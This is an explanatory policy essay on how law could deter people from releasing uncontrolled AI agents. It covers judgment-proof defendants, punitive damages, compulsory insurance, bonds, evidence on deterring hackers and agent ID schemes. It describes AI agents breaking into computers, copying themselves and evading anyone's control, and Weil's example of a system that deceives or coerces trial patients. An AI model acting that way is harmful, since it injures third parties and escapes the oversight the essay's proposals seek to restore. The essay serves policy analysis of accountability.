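Economists would call the man in the running example judgment-proof, because his assets would cover only part of the damages a court would award. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) set out the standard analysis of how such people behave.

### Why larger awards stop working

In Shavell's example, someone who owns $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he loses everything either way. The man who released the agent would owe $2 million but could lose at most $50,000. Since he gained $20,000, damages deter him only if he thinks the chance of paying is above 40%. The threshold would be the same if his agent did $100 million of damage. If the businesses could also seize the $20,000, he would have $70,000 to lose and the threshold would fall to about 29%.

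The businesses could also try to collect from his future wages, but he could probably discharge the debt in bankruptcy. The Supreme Court held in *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998) that the bankruptcy exception for "willful and malicious" injuries covers only injuries the debtor intended, not those he caused recklessly or carelessly.

Having little to lose also gives him less reason to be careful. If he had to pay the full $2 million, the $1,000 off switch and checks would be worth buying whenever his chance of having to pay exceeded 0.05%. With only $50,000 to lose, that chance has to exceed 2%.

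Shavell found that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose better monitoring costs $3,000 and cuts the chance of the damage from 10% to 5%, and the victims always sue. Under strict liability, the monitoring saves the man 5% of $50,000, or $2,500, so he doesn't buy it. Under negligence, he owes nothing if he has taken reasonable care, so the monitoring saves him 10% of $50,000, or $5,000, and he buys it. This counts against relying on strict liability for people with little money, though neither rule does much to deter someone determined to give up control.

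### The argument for prison

Fines and damages cost society less than prison does, so it makes sense to use them first. *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (Shavell, 1985) argues for penalties such as imprisonment when the sum needed to deter someone exceeds what he owns. That sum rises with his expected gain and with his chance of escaping punishment. For example, if a man with $50,000 in assets expected to gain $20,000 and had a 5% chance of being caught, only a penalty of more than $400,000 (20,000 / 0.05) would deter him. He could not pay that, but a prison term that he valued at a loss of $500,000 would be enough to deter him.

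A criminal court can also order him to compensate the businesses, and bankruptcy does not cancel restitution ordered under federal criminal law. But the court can order restitution only if he is convicted of a crime. The gap in hacking law for people who are reckless about a break-in is therefore most serious for defendants like him, whom damages cannot deter.

### Multiplying damages when wrongdoers escape

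Not being able to pay is a different problem from not being found. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that economists had used the same terms for both, and propose to separate them. The usual remedy for defendants who often escape is to charge more to those who don't. If h is the harm and p is the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay for it, a court should set damages at

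D = h / p.

On average he then pays p × D, which equals the harm. If p is 5%, the man's $2 million becomes $40 million.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that deterrence ordinarily justifies awards above the actual harm only when the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. A company with $100 million could pay the $40 million, so the larger award would give it a reason to be careful. The man would still lose $50,000 one time in 20, or $2,500 on average.

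American courts do not follow the formula. They award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond compensation, mainly to punish especially blameworthy conduct. Calandrillo (2012) objects that this underdeters defendants who behaved less outrageously but usually escape liability, and can overdeter those whose conduct was merely offensive.

The Constitution also limits the amount. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards would be valid if they were significantly more than nine times the compensation. In the example, the man would owe $38 million in punitive damages on top of $2 million in compensation, a ratio of 19 to 1. A ratio of 9 to 1 allows total damages of ten times the harm, which fully offsets the chance of escaping liability only when p is at least 10%. Some states set lower caps. *The Punitive Damages Calculus* (McMichael and Viscusi, 2017) found that caps reduced the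 size but not the frequency of punitive awards in a sample of trial verdicts.

### Gabriel Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Even a very large company is judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages, if the disaster is large enough. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the company that created it, so the company has no further financial reason to prevent an even higher death toll.

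Weil, who also argues for strict liability, would make companies pay for such risks before a disaster happens. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that revealed a risk of one too large to compensate. He gives the example of a system that cannot honestly recruit enough patients for a drug trial, so it deceives or coerces them, and some fall ill and sue. The company could afford to compensate these patients, but a system that would do this might have done something far worse.

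Suppose each time a company releases a model, there is a one-in-a-million chance of $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 million per release. If one release in a thousand leads to a smaller incident that has the same cause and whose damages the company can pay, courts should award $1 billion in punitive damages for each of those incidents ($1 million × 1,000). The company then expects to pay $1 million per release, which equals the expected harm.

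Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for one claimant's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, CP is the claimant's own loss, and CT is the total payable harm that the defendant's conduct was expected to cause. EP measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if halving the expected injury also halves that risk, and 0.2 if halving the injury reduces the risk by 10%. EA is the average of this measure over all payable harms. If the incident in the example costs one claimant $2 million, CT is $2,000 (2 million / 1,000). If EP equals EA, the formula again gives $1 billion.

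A company might respond by making small incidents rarer without reducing the risk of a disaster. If it halved their frequency, the formula would double the punitive damages for each one to $2 billion, so the expected total would stay the same. The formula fails if the company eliminates small incidents. Weil accepts that his plan would work poorly if companies expect few warnings before a disaster.

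It could influence a company with billions of dollars to lose, but not the man:

| Defendant's assets | Pays if ordered to pay $2 million | Pays if ordered to pay $40 million | Pays if ordered to pay $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $100 million | $2 million | $40 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $2 million | $40 million | $1 billion |

Current law limits punitive damages even against large companies. Weil notes that they require malice or recklessness, and that no court has based them on harm that never happened. They are easier to win against a releaser who cannot pay them than against a company that took precautions, because the releaser's recklessness is easier to prove.

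Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to adopt his plan, but a legislature cannot remove a constitutional limit on punitive damages. A $1 billion award would be 500 times the claimant's $2 million. An award of nine times that $2 million would be $18 million, and the company would expect to pay only $18,000 per release for a $1 million risk. Judges may consider potential harm as well as actual harm, but in 2007 the Supreme Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, who would include most victims of a catastrophe.

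Jurors would also struggle with the arithmetic. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, Viscusi gave punitive damages formulas to 353 people eligible for jury service, and few reached the right figure. Many abandoned the formula when they saw a different number in a lawyer's demand or in news of a similar award. Weil's formula also requires an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, which he hopes experts could draw from tests of the model. If two experts' estimates differed by a factor of 100, the resulting awards would too.

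### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require companies that train or deploy advanced AI to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Companies would then have to pay premiums before launch, rather than face only a remote threat of damages. He was still presenting this proposal alongside strict liability and punitive damages in February 2026, according to a talk notice from Harvard College (2026).

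People who cannot pay damages have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the man bought $2 million of cover, 97.5% of his premium would pay for liability above his $50,000, which he would never have to bear. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that only a mandate can solve this, and cites supporting research on environmental damage. In one of those studies, Judson Boomhower examined a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to arrange financial cover for their liabilities. Some small producers left the industry, and environmental outcomes improved.

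A mandate could have a similar effect on the man. Before the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be the chance of the damage multiplied by $2 million. If that chance were above 1%, he would pay more than his $20,000 gain, and at 10% the premium would be $200,000. He would then have to abandon the plan or make the agent safer.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that compulsory insurance strengthens the incentive to take care if insurers can observe precautions and adjust the premium. If they cannot, it weakens the incentive, because the insured person has less of their own money at risk. An insurer could check before launch that an agent had a working off switch, but could not easily check that the releaser kept using it.

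Few insurers would knowingly cover the release of an uncontrolled AI agent. Standard liability policies exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended, and courts may refuse to enforce coverage for conduct that violates public policy. A policy might still cover recklessness, because being aware of a risk differs from expecting harm. But some states, including California, do not let people insure against punitive damages.

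Insurers have also begun to exclude AI more broadly. They used to cover many AI losses because ordinary business policies did not mention them, which lawyers call "silent AI" (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers any machine-learning model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code, so most current AI agents would fit.

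By July, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, according to a lawyer cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Lyons considers their caution rational, because one faulty AI system can produce thousands of identical claims and insurers have few past losses to base prices on.

Cyber insurance, which mainly covers a business's own losses from attacks, has changed less. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that insurers were mostly clarifying policy wording, though some were discussing exclusions for events that hit many organisations at once. The insurer QBE said its cyber policies still cover losses when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. Some of the 400 businesses could therefore recover from their own insurers.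 Those insurers could sue the man, but he would have only $50,000 to pay them.

Public funds could compensate the rest. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses no-fault schemes, which pay victims of AI agents without deciding who was to blame. Some American states already run funds for people injured by drivers who cannot pay. A similar fund for AI agents would help the businesses but give the man no reason to keep control of his agent.

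New insurance products for AI agents tend to require the supervision a releaser wants to avoid. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, as Insurance Business reported in *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes to estimate losses from records of what an agent does and how its owner uses it. Insurers cannot get these records after launch if nobody can observe the agent.

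The harder problem is enforcement. States can check car insurance because they register cars and police can stop drivers, and a regulator could find most companies that train frontier models. Nobody has to register an agent before starting it on a rented server, so the man could skip the insurance. His assets would limit what a fine could collect, just as they limit damages. But a law could make it a crime to knowingly launch an uncontrolled agent without insurance. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that he knew he was giving up control and had no insurance, not that he intended a break-in.

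### Bonds and stakes

A bond is money that the operator deposits before launch and loses if the agent does harm. It doesn't increase the assets a poor operator has to lose, but victims can collect it without finding him. Suppose the man had to deposit his entire $50,000, and the people holding it could verify 80% of harmful incidents. If his agent was certain to cause one, he would expect to lose $40,000, twice his $20,000 gain, even if the police never identified him.

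The amount is hard to set. A $2 million bond would guarantee full compensation in the running example, but almost no hobbyist could afford it. Shavell objects that such requirements exclude people who could pay for the harm they are likely to cause but not for the worst case. In his example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but the expected damage is only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude some people who would willingly pay the $100,000.

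Several proposals from 2026 would build deposits into the software that agents use. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the company providing an agent makes a promise about what the agent will do, such as emailing only one approved address, and deposits money to back it. Software records the agent's actions. A user who thinks the company has broken its promise posts a smaller bond, a verifier checks the record, and the system pays valid claims from the deposit. This protects the company's customers, but the 400 businesses were not customers and had been promised nothing.

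*Resourced Authority* (2026) comes closer to dealing with strangers. Under its proposal, an operator would risk only his bond if his agent stayed within authorised limits, but would face unlimited liability if it went outside them. A solvent company has good reason to accept these terms, but someone with only $50,000 could lose no more than that even under unlimited liability.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing time instead of money and forfeit it for violations, but leaves the detailed design to later work. Losing the deposit might slow an agent that nobody can switch off, if it had no other source of computing. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) would let agents with no assets stake their reputations. But Xu also wants anyone to be able to create an identity for an agent without approval. As *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*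 (2026) points out, an agent with a bad record could then return under a new identity.

Marketplaces and payment services could check for bonds and refuse to deal with agents that lack them. This would put pressure on an agent that needs customers to earn money. It would not stop an agent that steals by breaking into computers, because that agent does not need anyone to agree to deal with it.

### Shell companies

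The man could also form a company, put $1,000 into it and have it rent the servers. A company's owners normally do not have to pay its debts, and Shavell noted in 1986 that Delaware did not require a minimum amount of capital. If the victims could reach only the company's $1,000, damages could not deter the man from a release worth $20,000 to him, even if he was certain to lose the $1,000.

The businesses could still sue the man who launched the agent, because a person who commits a tort is generally liable for it himself, even if he was acting for a company. They could also ask a court to "pierce the corporate veil", which means making a company's owners pay its debts. American courts do this reluctantly, usually when the owners have treated the company's money as their own or used the company to commit fraud. Courts may also consider whether the company had too little capital for its business.

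Piercing the veil is most useful when the owner is rich. If a large AI company put its riskiest agents into a subsidiary with almost no assets, reaching the parent could add billions of dollars to what victims can collect. Shavell argues that extending liability in this way reduces risk to the extent that the additional party has assets and can control the injurer. In the man's case, piercing the veil would give the businesses access to the same $50,000.

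A shell company may be more useful to him for hiding his identity. Xu observes that an agent operating through one still depends on human directors or beneficiaries, so investigators have someone to look for. But public company records often do not name the real owner, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a rule that would have made them report their owners to the government.

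## Whether punishment deters computer offenders

Deterring someone who cannot pay damages depends mostly on the threat of prison. In the simplest version of Becker's formula, doubling the chance of punishment should deter him as much as doubling his loss from it. Research on real offenders finds that the chance of punishment matters more than the size of the loss.

### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have long held that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and Nagin, in *Deterrence*, finds considerable evidence for this view. He refines it by arguing that the likelihood of being caught by the police deters people more than the severity of whatever happens afterwards. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research agency, NIJ, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

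Part of the explanation is that criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes, according to the department's Office of Justice Programs, so a longer maximum sentence may not change anyone's estimate of S. Impatience probably matters too. If an offender gives each further year in prison 80% of the weight of the year before, doubling a five-year sentence raises his S by only about a third, whereas doubling the chance of punishment still doubles p × S. On this evidence, Congress would gain little by lengthening the five-year maximum for reckless damage to a computer.

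The finding has limits because much of the evidence comes from putting more police on the streets, where burglars can see them, and rented servers have no such patrols. NIJ also quotes Nagin's caution that deterrent effects range from none to seemingly very large. Penalties still matter, since people fear arrest partly because of what may follow.

### How often computer crime leads to an arrest

Arrest rates for computer crime are hard to establish. *Countering the Cyber Enforcement Gap*, by the American think tank Third Way, notes that cross-national statistics on cybercrime are difficult to assess. Third Way estimated in 2018 that about three in every 1,000 cyber incidents reported in the United States led to an arrest. If the man in the running example took 0.3% as his own risk, a punishment would deter him only if he valued it as a loss of more than about $6.7 million ($20,000 / 0.003).

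But that estimate measures arrests per incident, and one offender may be responsible for many incidents. Someone behind 100 incidents would have about a 26% chance of arrest if each carried an independent 0.3% risk. The man's 400 break-ins all come from one launch, so their risks are not independent. Tracing any one of them might be enough to find him, and hiding the launch well might protect him from all 400 investigations.

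The risk of arrest can also be roughly estimated for people who buy denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website or home internet connection offline by flooding it with traffic. Sites known as booters carry out these attacks for anyone who pays, typically $10 to $20 a month. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, describes a December 2016 operation against booter customers in which police in 13 countries arrested 34 people and interviewed and cautioned 101. A single booter, vDOS, had tens of thousands of users. If only 10,000 people in those countries had used booters, the police would have arrested about one in 300.

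The people who run booters face a higher risk of arrest. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a campaign that began in December 2022, when the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest booters. American and British police arrested seven people at about the same time. If each ran a different booter, police arrested operators of 15% of the seized services. In December 2024 police seized another 27 booters and arrested three operators, or 11% on the same assumption.

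These percentages cover only arrests announced around the time of a seizure, not convictions or an operator's risk over several years in the business. Police had also singled out these booters, which advertised publicly and took payments from strangers. If the man in the example faced a 15% risk, a punishment he considered as bad as losing about $133,000 would be enough to deter him, and he considers prison as bad as losing $500,000. But he doesn't need to attract customers, so he can be much harder to notice.

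### Short dips after arrests and seizures

*The Deterrent Effect of Enforcement Against Computer Hackers* (Png and Wang, 2007) was an early attempt to measure deterrence. It adapted a method used in finance to measure how an announcement moves a share price. Png and Wang collected 49 news reports of arrests and convictions of hackers in eight countries between January 2004 and August 2006. For each report, they predicted how many attacks would have come from that country without the enforcement, based on its unemployment rate and the number of newly published software flaws. Over a 15-day window around the report, the actual number was on average 36% lower than predicted. The reduction ranged from 10% in the United States to 85% in Spain.

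There are several reasons to doubt that figure. The window opened seven days before each report, to allow for leaks, so some of the drop may have come before the news that supposedly caused it. When Png and Wang extended the window by a week, the effect shrank substantially in five countries but grew in Spain and the Netherlands, and they had no good explanation for the difference. Some countries had very few reports. The study also could not separate prison sentences from other punishments, so it does not measure the effect of severity.

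They were much more cautious in a later journal article with a third researcher, *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement* (Png, Wang and Wang, 2008), which found only limited evidence that enforcement deters attacks within the same country. The 36% figure is therefore a poor basis for policy.

Research on booters has better data. Collier and colleagues used records from decoy servers, which attackers mistake for machines that will amplify their traffic, and checked them against the attack totals that booters publish to impress customers. They estimated how many attacks to expect each week from June 2016 to April 2019, given the season and the rising trend. Attacks fell significantly below this estimate in five periods, each of which followed a well-known event. Vu and colleagues applied a similar model to the seizures of 2022 and 2023, using four sets of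 attack data.

| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter market (October 2016) | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man involved in vDOS (December 2017) | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, then the biggest booter (April 2018) | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of a Mirai author, and other police action (October 2018) | −40% | 8 weeks |
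| FBI seizes 15 booter addresses and arrests three operators (December 2018) | −32% | 10 weeks |
| FBI seizes 49 booter addresses (December 2022) | −20% to −40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Authorities seize 13 more (May 2023) | No clear change | None |

Sentencing had no consistent effect. The two offenders whose sentencings appear in the table avoided prison, one with a suspended sentence and the other with home confinement. Over the same years, a British court gave the operator of a booter called Titaniumstresser 24 months in custody, later cut to 21, and an American court gave one of the people behind LizardStresser three months in prison. Neither of these two sentences coincided with a significant fall in attacks. This fits the general finding that the severity of punishment matters little, but so few cases cannot establish it. Other police action may also explain much of the fall in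 October 2018.

Closing many booter services at once had longer-lasting effects than closing Webstresser alone. Much of that may be due to reduced supply rather than fear of the police, since customers who cannot find a working booter cannot buy an attack. Collier and colleagues doubt that they observed deterrence in the classical sense, in which offenders recalculate their risk. They think police action worked partly by undermining a common belief among booter users that the attacks were harmless and effectively legal.

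The researchers found the drops first and then looked for events that might explain them. They had many arrests and court cases to choose from, so some matches could be coincidences, and they are careful about claiming cause and effect. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. For example, the Webstresser takedown preceded large falls in the United States and Germany but no significant fall in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens. The 2022 seizures came just before Christmas, when attacks often fall anyway, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit.

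Even at face value, the effects are modest. A 32% fall that lasts ten weeks prevents about 6% of a year's attacks.

### How booters recovered

Vu and colleagues could watch the recovery closely because they hosted the page to which seized addresses redirected visitors. Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most used a web address closely resembling their old one. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 returned, including nine that the authorities had already seized once. The median time from registering a new address to reopening fell from eight hours to two.

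The other 23 booters from the December seizures never returned, which is some evidence of deterrence. One operator told customers that the income was risky and that more police action was coming. Another offered the site's source code for sale. But the operators who stayed were probably the most committed, which may be why the May seizures had so little effect.

Closing a booter did lasting damage to that business without reducing the demand for attacks. Booters that reopened drew 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, yet the worldwide number of attacks was back to normal within about six weeks, possibly because customers moved to new booters or other methods. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures.

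Political attackers can recover even faster. After police acted against the pro-Russian group NoName057 in July 2025, its attacks stopped for only eight days, according to Alvarez (2025).

### Offenders who move elsewhere

A fall in attacks in one place may also mean attackers have moved elsewhere. Png and colleagues (2008) found compelling evidence of this: when the United States took action against hackers, attacks from other countries rose substantially.

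The largest estimates of deterrence come from research on the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that commits countries to outlaw hacking and help each other investigate it. Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang studied denial-of-service attacks on computers in 106 countries, using data from 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Twenty-three of the countries had signed the treaty, 12 of them with reservations about particular sections. According to a summary by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2017), enforcing the treaty reduced attacks by an average of 11.8%. In countries that enforced it without reservations, the reduction was as much as 68.7%, and the number of victims could have fallen by 96 per country per day.

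Countries that enforced the treaty with reservations saw no such decline. One reservation concerned preserving stored computer data for investigators in other countries, and the researchers infer that attackers worry about international cooperation. That would fit the finding on certainty, since investigators cannot identify attackers from data that nobody preserved.

But the study counted attacks according to the victim's country, and attacks on countries outside the treaty rose. Some of the reduction therefore came from attackers switching targets, and the worldwide reduction must have been smaller than the headline figures. Countries that signed may also have been improving their defences at the time, which would make them less attractive targets even without the threat of punishment.

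In an earlier paper, *Cyber Attacks*, two of the three researchers (Wang and Kim, 2009) used data on 62 countries from 2003 to 2007 and estimated that joining the treaty reduced attacks originating in a country by between 16% and 25%. Counting attacks by origin comes closer to measuring how many offenders were deterred, but it is still imperfect because an attack that appears to come from Germany may come from someone in another country who has hijacked a German computer.

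Attackers can change their methods as well as their targets. After the FBI's action in December 2018, the number of attacks recorded by the decoy servers leveled off, but the totals that booters reported were growing again by March 2019. Collier and colleagues think booters had moved to networks of hijacked computers, whose attacks the decoys cannot detect. Some attackers also retaliated. In the four weeks after Dutch police led the takedown of Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands were 146% higher than expected.

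### Warnings

Telling people about the law costs much less than arresting them. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters, warning them that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets, which had been rising throughout 2017, stopped rising while the adverts ran and for a couple of months afterwards, even as attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Vu and colleagues put the cost of the adverts at a few thousand pounds.

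Collier and colleagues think the adverts mainly kept new customers from starting. The comparison with the United States makes this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after study, but it covers only one campaign in one country. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) evaluated seven later campaigns, run in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, by comparing changes in attacks between countries. They found mixed effects that did not clearly amount to a reduction.

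Researchers have tested warnings on hackers more rigorously, in randomised experiments. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up computers for hackers to break into and randomly chose which ones would show intruders a legal warning. They recorded 1,058 break-ins on 86 computers in one experiment and 3,768 on 502 in another. The warning did not make intruders leave at once or come back less often, but it shortened their visits. It shortened repeat visits less on computers with fast connections, which are more useful to an attacker.

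A later experiment by Maimon and other colleagues, *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, looked at what intruders did once inside. The warning reduced harmful commands by intruders with ordinary access, but not by those who had taken over an administrator's account. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*, the warning had no statistically significant effect overall on whether intruders explored the computer or changed file permissions. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's rating service for crime-prevention programmes, rates the banners "Ineffective".

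However, these experiments are a weak test of deterrence. A banner adds a threat without making arrest more likely. Automated programs also carry out most break-ins to such decoy computers, so in many cases nobody may have read the warning. Similarly, an uncontrolled AI agent could read a banner on one of the 400 business computers, and might even turn back, but the man who released it would never see the warning.

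### How far the evidence applies to releasing an AI agent

None of these studies measures whether punishment deters people from releasing AI agents. They cover hackers and booter users, most of whom offend repeatedly, often for money or status. Someone who releases an agent may do it only once.

Temporary deterrence may be worth less against agent releases than against booter attacks. If news of an arrest scares booter customers for six weeks, most of the attacks they would have launched in that time never happen. But someone who waits six weeks to release an agent may do just as much damage later. The delay still helps if businesses use the time to fix their software or the person loses interest. A drop in releases after a well-publicised arrest would not show that the arrest had prevented any, because they might only have been delayed.

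Arrests also achieve less when the offender has released an uncontrolled agent. When police arrest the operator of a booter, they can shut the service down, and he cannot easily start another from jail. Some of the fall in attacks in the booter studies therefore comes from incapacitation, which means removing an offender's ability to act. Arresting the man in the example would not stop the agent already running, so the main benefit would be to deter other people.

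The most effective police operations targeted booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. Booters must be easy for customers to find, so police can find them too, and closing several at once leaves customers without an alternative. Someone who releases an AI agent alone doesn't need to attract customers, only a server and software he can download.

Booter users are also unusually careless. Vu and colleagues found that only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies or similar services that hide a visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. They resemble someone who might carelessly release an agent out of curiosity more than someone who plans to profit from it and takes care not to be traced. Qiu-Hong Wang told Asian Scientist's *A Head For Hacker-nomics* (2018) that law also seems less effective at deterring hackers who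 want to be able to attack on a large scale. An agent that copies itself would give them that ability.

The general finding that certainty of punishment deters more than severity probably carries over to people who release AI agents, because ignorance of sentences and impatience are not limited to burglars and hackers. Someone deciding whether to release an agent is unlikely to know whether the maximum sentence is five years or ten, but may well have an opinion about whether anyone could trace them. The evidence favours better tracing over longer sentences if lawmakers have to choose.

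A treaty can push booter customers towards victims in other countries, because they choose their targets. Someone who tells an agent to earn money may not choose any victims, so a treaty would be more likely to affect where they live or rent servers.

Enforcement can also deter people who have done nothing wrong. Many countries have made it a crime to produce, share or possess hacking tools with criminal intent. Wang, Geng and Kim (2024), in *Chilling Effect of the Enforcement of Computer Misuse Act*, found that when authorities enforced such a law, users of public hacking forums posted less about cybersecurity, even on topics the law did not target. A broad offence of recklessly deploying an AI agent could similarly deter researchers who test agents and hobbyists who can switch theirs off. They may be easier to deter than people who knowingly release uncontrolled agents, since they have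 more to lose and less reason to hide.

Advertising may be the most promising of these methods for careless experimenters, who might stop if they learned that releasing an uncontrolled agent was a crime. The British adverts could state plainly that the attacks were illegal. But current American hacking law may not cover someone who releases an agent without meaning it to break into anything, so American police could not yet advertise that doing so is a crime.

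## Identification and registration of AI agents

Agent IDs are one way to make agents easier to trace, which may deter more people than longer sentences do. An agent ID is a verifiable record that links an agent to the person or company responsible for it. A website could ask for the ID before dealing with the agent, and a victim could use it later to find out whom to sue.

### Agent, operator and model

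A record can identify the agent, its operator or the model it runs on. Only the operator can pay damages or go to prison.

| What the record identifies | In the running example | What the 400 businesses learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The program running on the man's rented servers | That the same agent broke into all 400 computers |
| Operator | The man | Whom to sue |
| Model | The open-weight model he downloaded | That the culprit is one of the many people who have a copy |

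A short code computed from a model's parameters makes the model easy to identify, because the code is the same for every exact copy. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes such a code as only a partial identifier, because two agents built from the same release share it.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance" of a system (roughly, one chat session or one running agent). Instances of the same model can behave very differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID would contain a unique identifier and attributes such as technical documentation, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. If an agent copied itself, investigators could use the IDs of these related agents to trace a copy back to the original.

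The company that runs an agent for its users would normally issue the agent's ID. The ID would not have to name the user, and the paper suggests attaching a user identifier only when the stakes are high.

### How an ID could work, step by step

The most detailed scheme comes from South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. It extends the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another, such as Google. If the man in the running example had wanted to run his agent openly, it might have worked like this:

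1. He logs in to an identity provider, a company that vouches for its users to other websites. It issues a token, a small signed file, with information about him.
2. He registers his agent with the provider. The agent gets a token of its own, containing a unique identifier and perhaps a description of what it can do.
3. He signs a third token, the delegation token, which authorises this agent to act for him. It refers to the other two, sets limits on what the agent may do, and states when the permission expires. He signs it with a private key, a secret number known only to him. Anybody can check the signature against a matching public key, but nobody can forge it without the private one.
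4. The agent presents the tokens to a website. The website checks the signatures, confirms that the permission is still valid and covers the request, and records the agent's identifier.
5. If the agent does damage, the victim or the police take that identifier to the provider, which discloses the man's name if the law requires it.

The last step depends on how much the provider knows. South and colleagues would allow the token to rest on just an email account, which doesn't help investigators if it is in a false name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses a stronger version in which a trusted intermediary holds the operator's legal identity and reveals it only when needed. Internet service providers already do something similar when they identify customers in criminal investigations.

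The scheme also has to stop attackers from altering an ID on its way to the website, forging one in a reputable company's name, or attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. According to the 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, ordinary encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. Preventing the use of a genuine ID on a different agent requires tying the ID cryptographically to what the original agent sends.

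That paper considers a user whose agent makes scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, some of them run by different AI companies, and each shows its ID to the telephone service. When victims complain, the police match the call records to the IDs, obtain warrants for the AI companies' logs, and follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. The police might have found the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, and the paper cautiously concludes that IDs might only save them time. Saving time still matters if a host deletes its logs after a few weeks.

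A delegation token would be good evidence that the agent belonged to the man, which is most of what the 400 businesses have to prove in a negligence claim. It would help prosecutors less, because they would also need to show that he meant the agent to enter other people's computers, and a token authorising only lawful work would support his denial.

Expiry dates on an agent's permission could restore a little of the control that its releaser gives up. If the permission lapsed every day unless the releaser renewed it, websites that checked would stop dealing with the agent soon after it was abandoned, although it would still be running. But the releaser could choose an expiry date ten years ahead, so websites would have to reject long permissions. The releaser could also leave a private key with the agent so that it could renew its own permission, and websites could not easily tell who had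 signed the renewal.

### Voluntary schemes

In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described identity systems for agents as too new for anyone to know whether they would work at scale. Companies have since moved fastest on signing web traffic. The main protocol, Web Bot Auth, is a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical rules. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September version.

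Under the draft, an agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address, and the website fetches the public key to check the signature. The website can then recognise the agent on later visits more reliably than by a program's self-reported name. The security company Akamai already lets its customers allow, challenge, delay or block agents that sign, according to its report *The new reality of automated traffic*. Its competitor Cloudflare runs programmes for registered bots and signed agents.

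Web Bot Auth would do little to help trace someone who releases an uncontrolled agent. A valid signature proves only that the sender holds a key published at a particular web address. It does not show "who operates the Agent, whether the Agent is benign", or whether anyone authorised the request. Signing is optional, and an operator can abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major write that the protocol is for "honest clients that want to be recognised". It could still give investigators a lead, because somebody had to register the web address.

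Payment companies have a stronger interest in knowing who is responsible. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which the user signs a mandate for a particular transaction and a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants. A signed mandate comes much closer to identifying a person than a signed web request does, because the payment is normally linked to a bank account.

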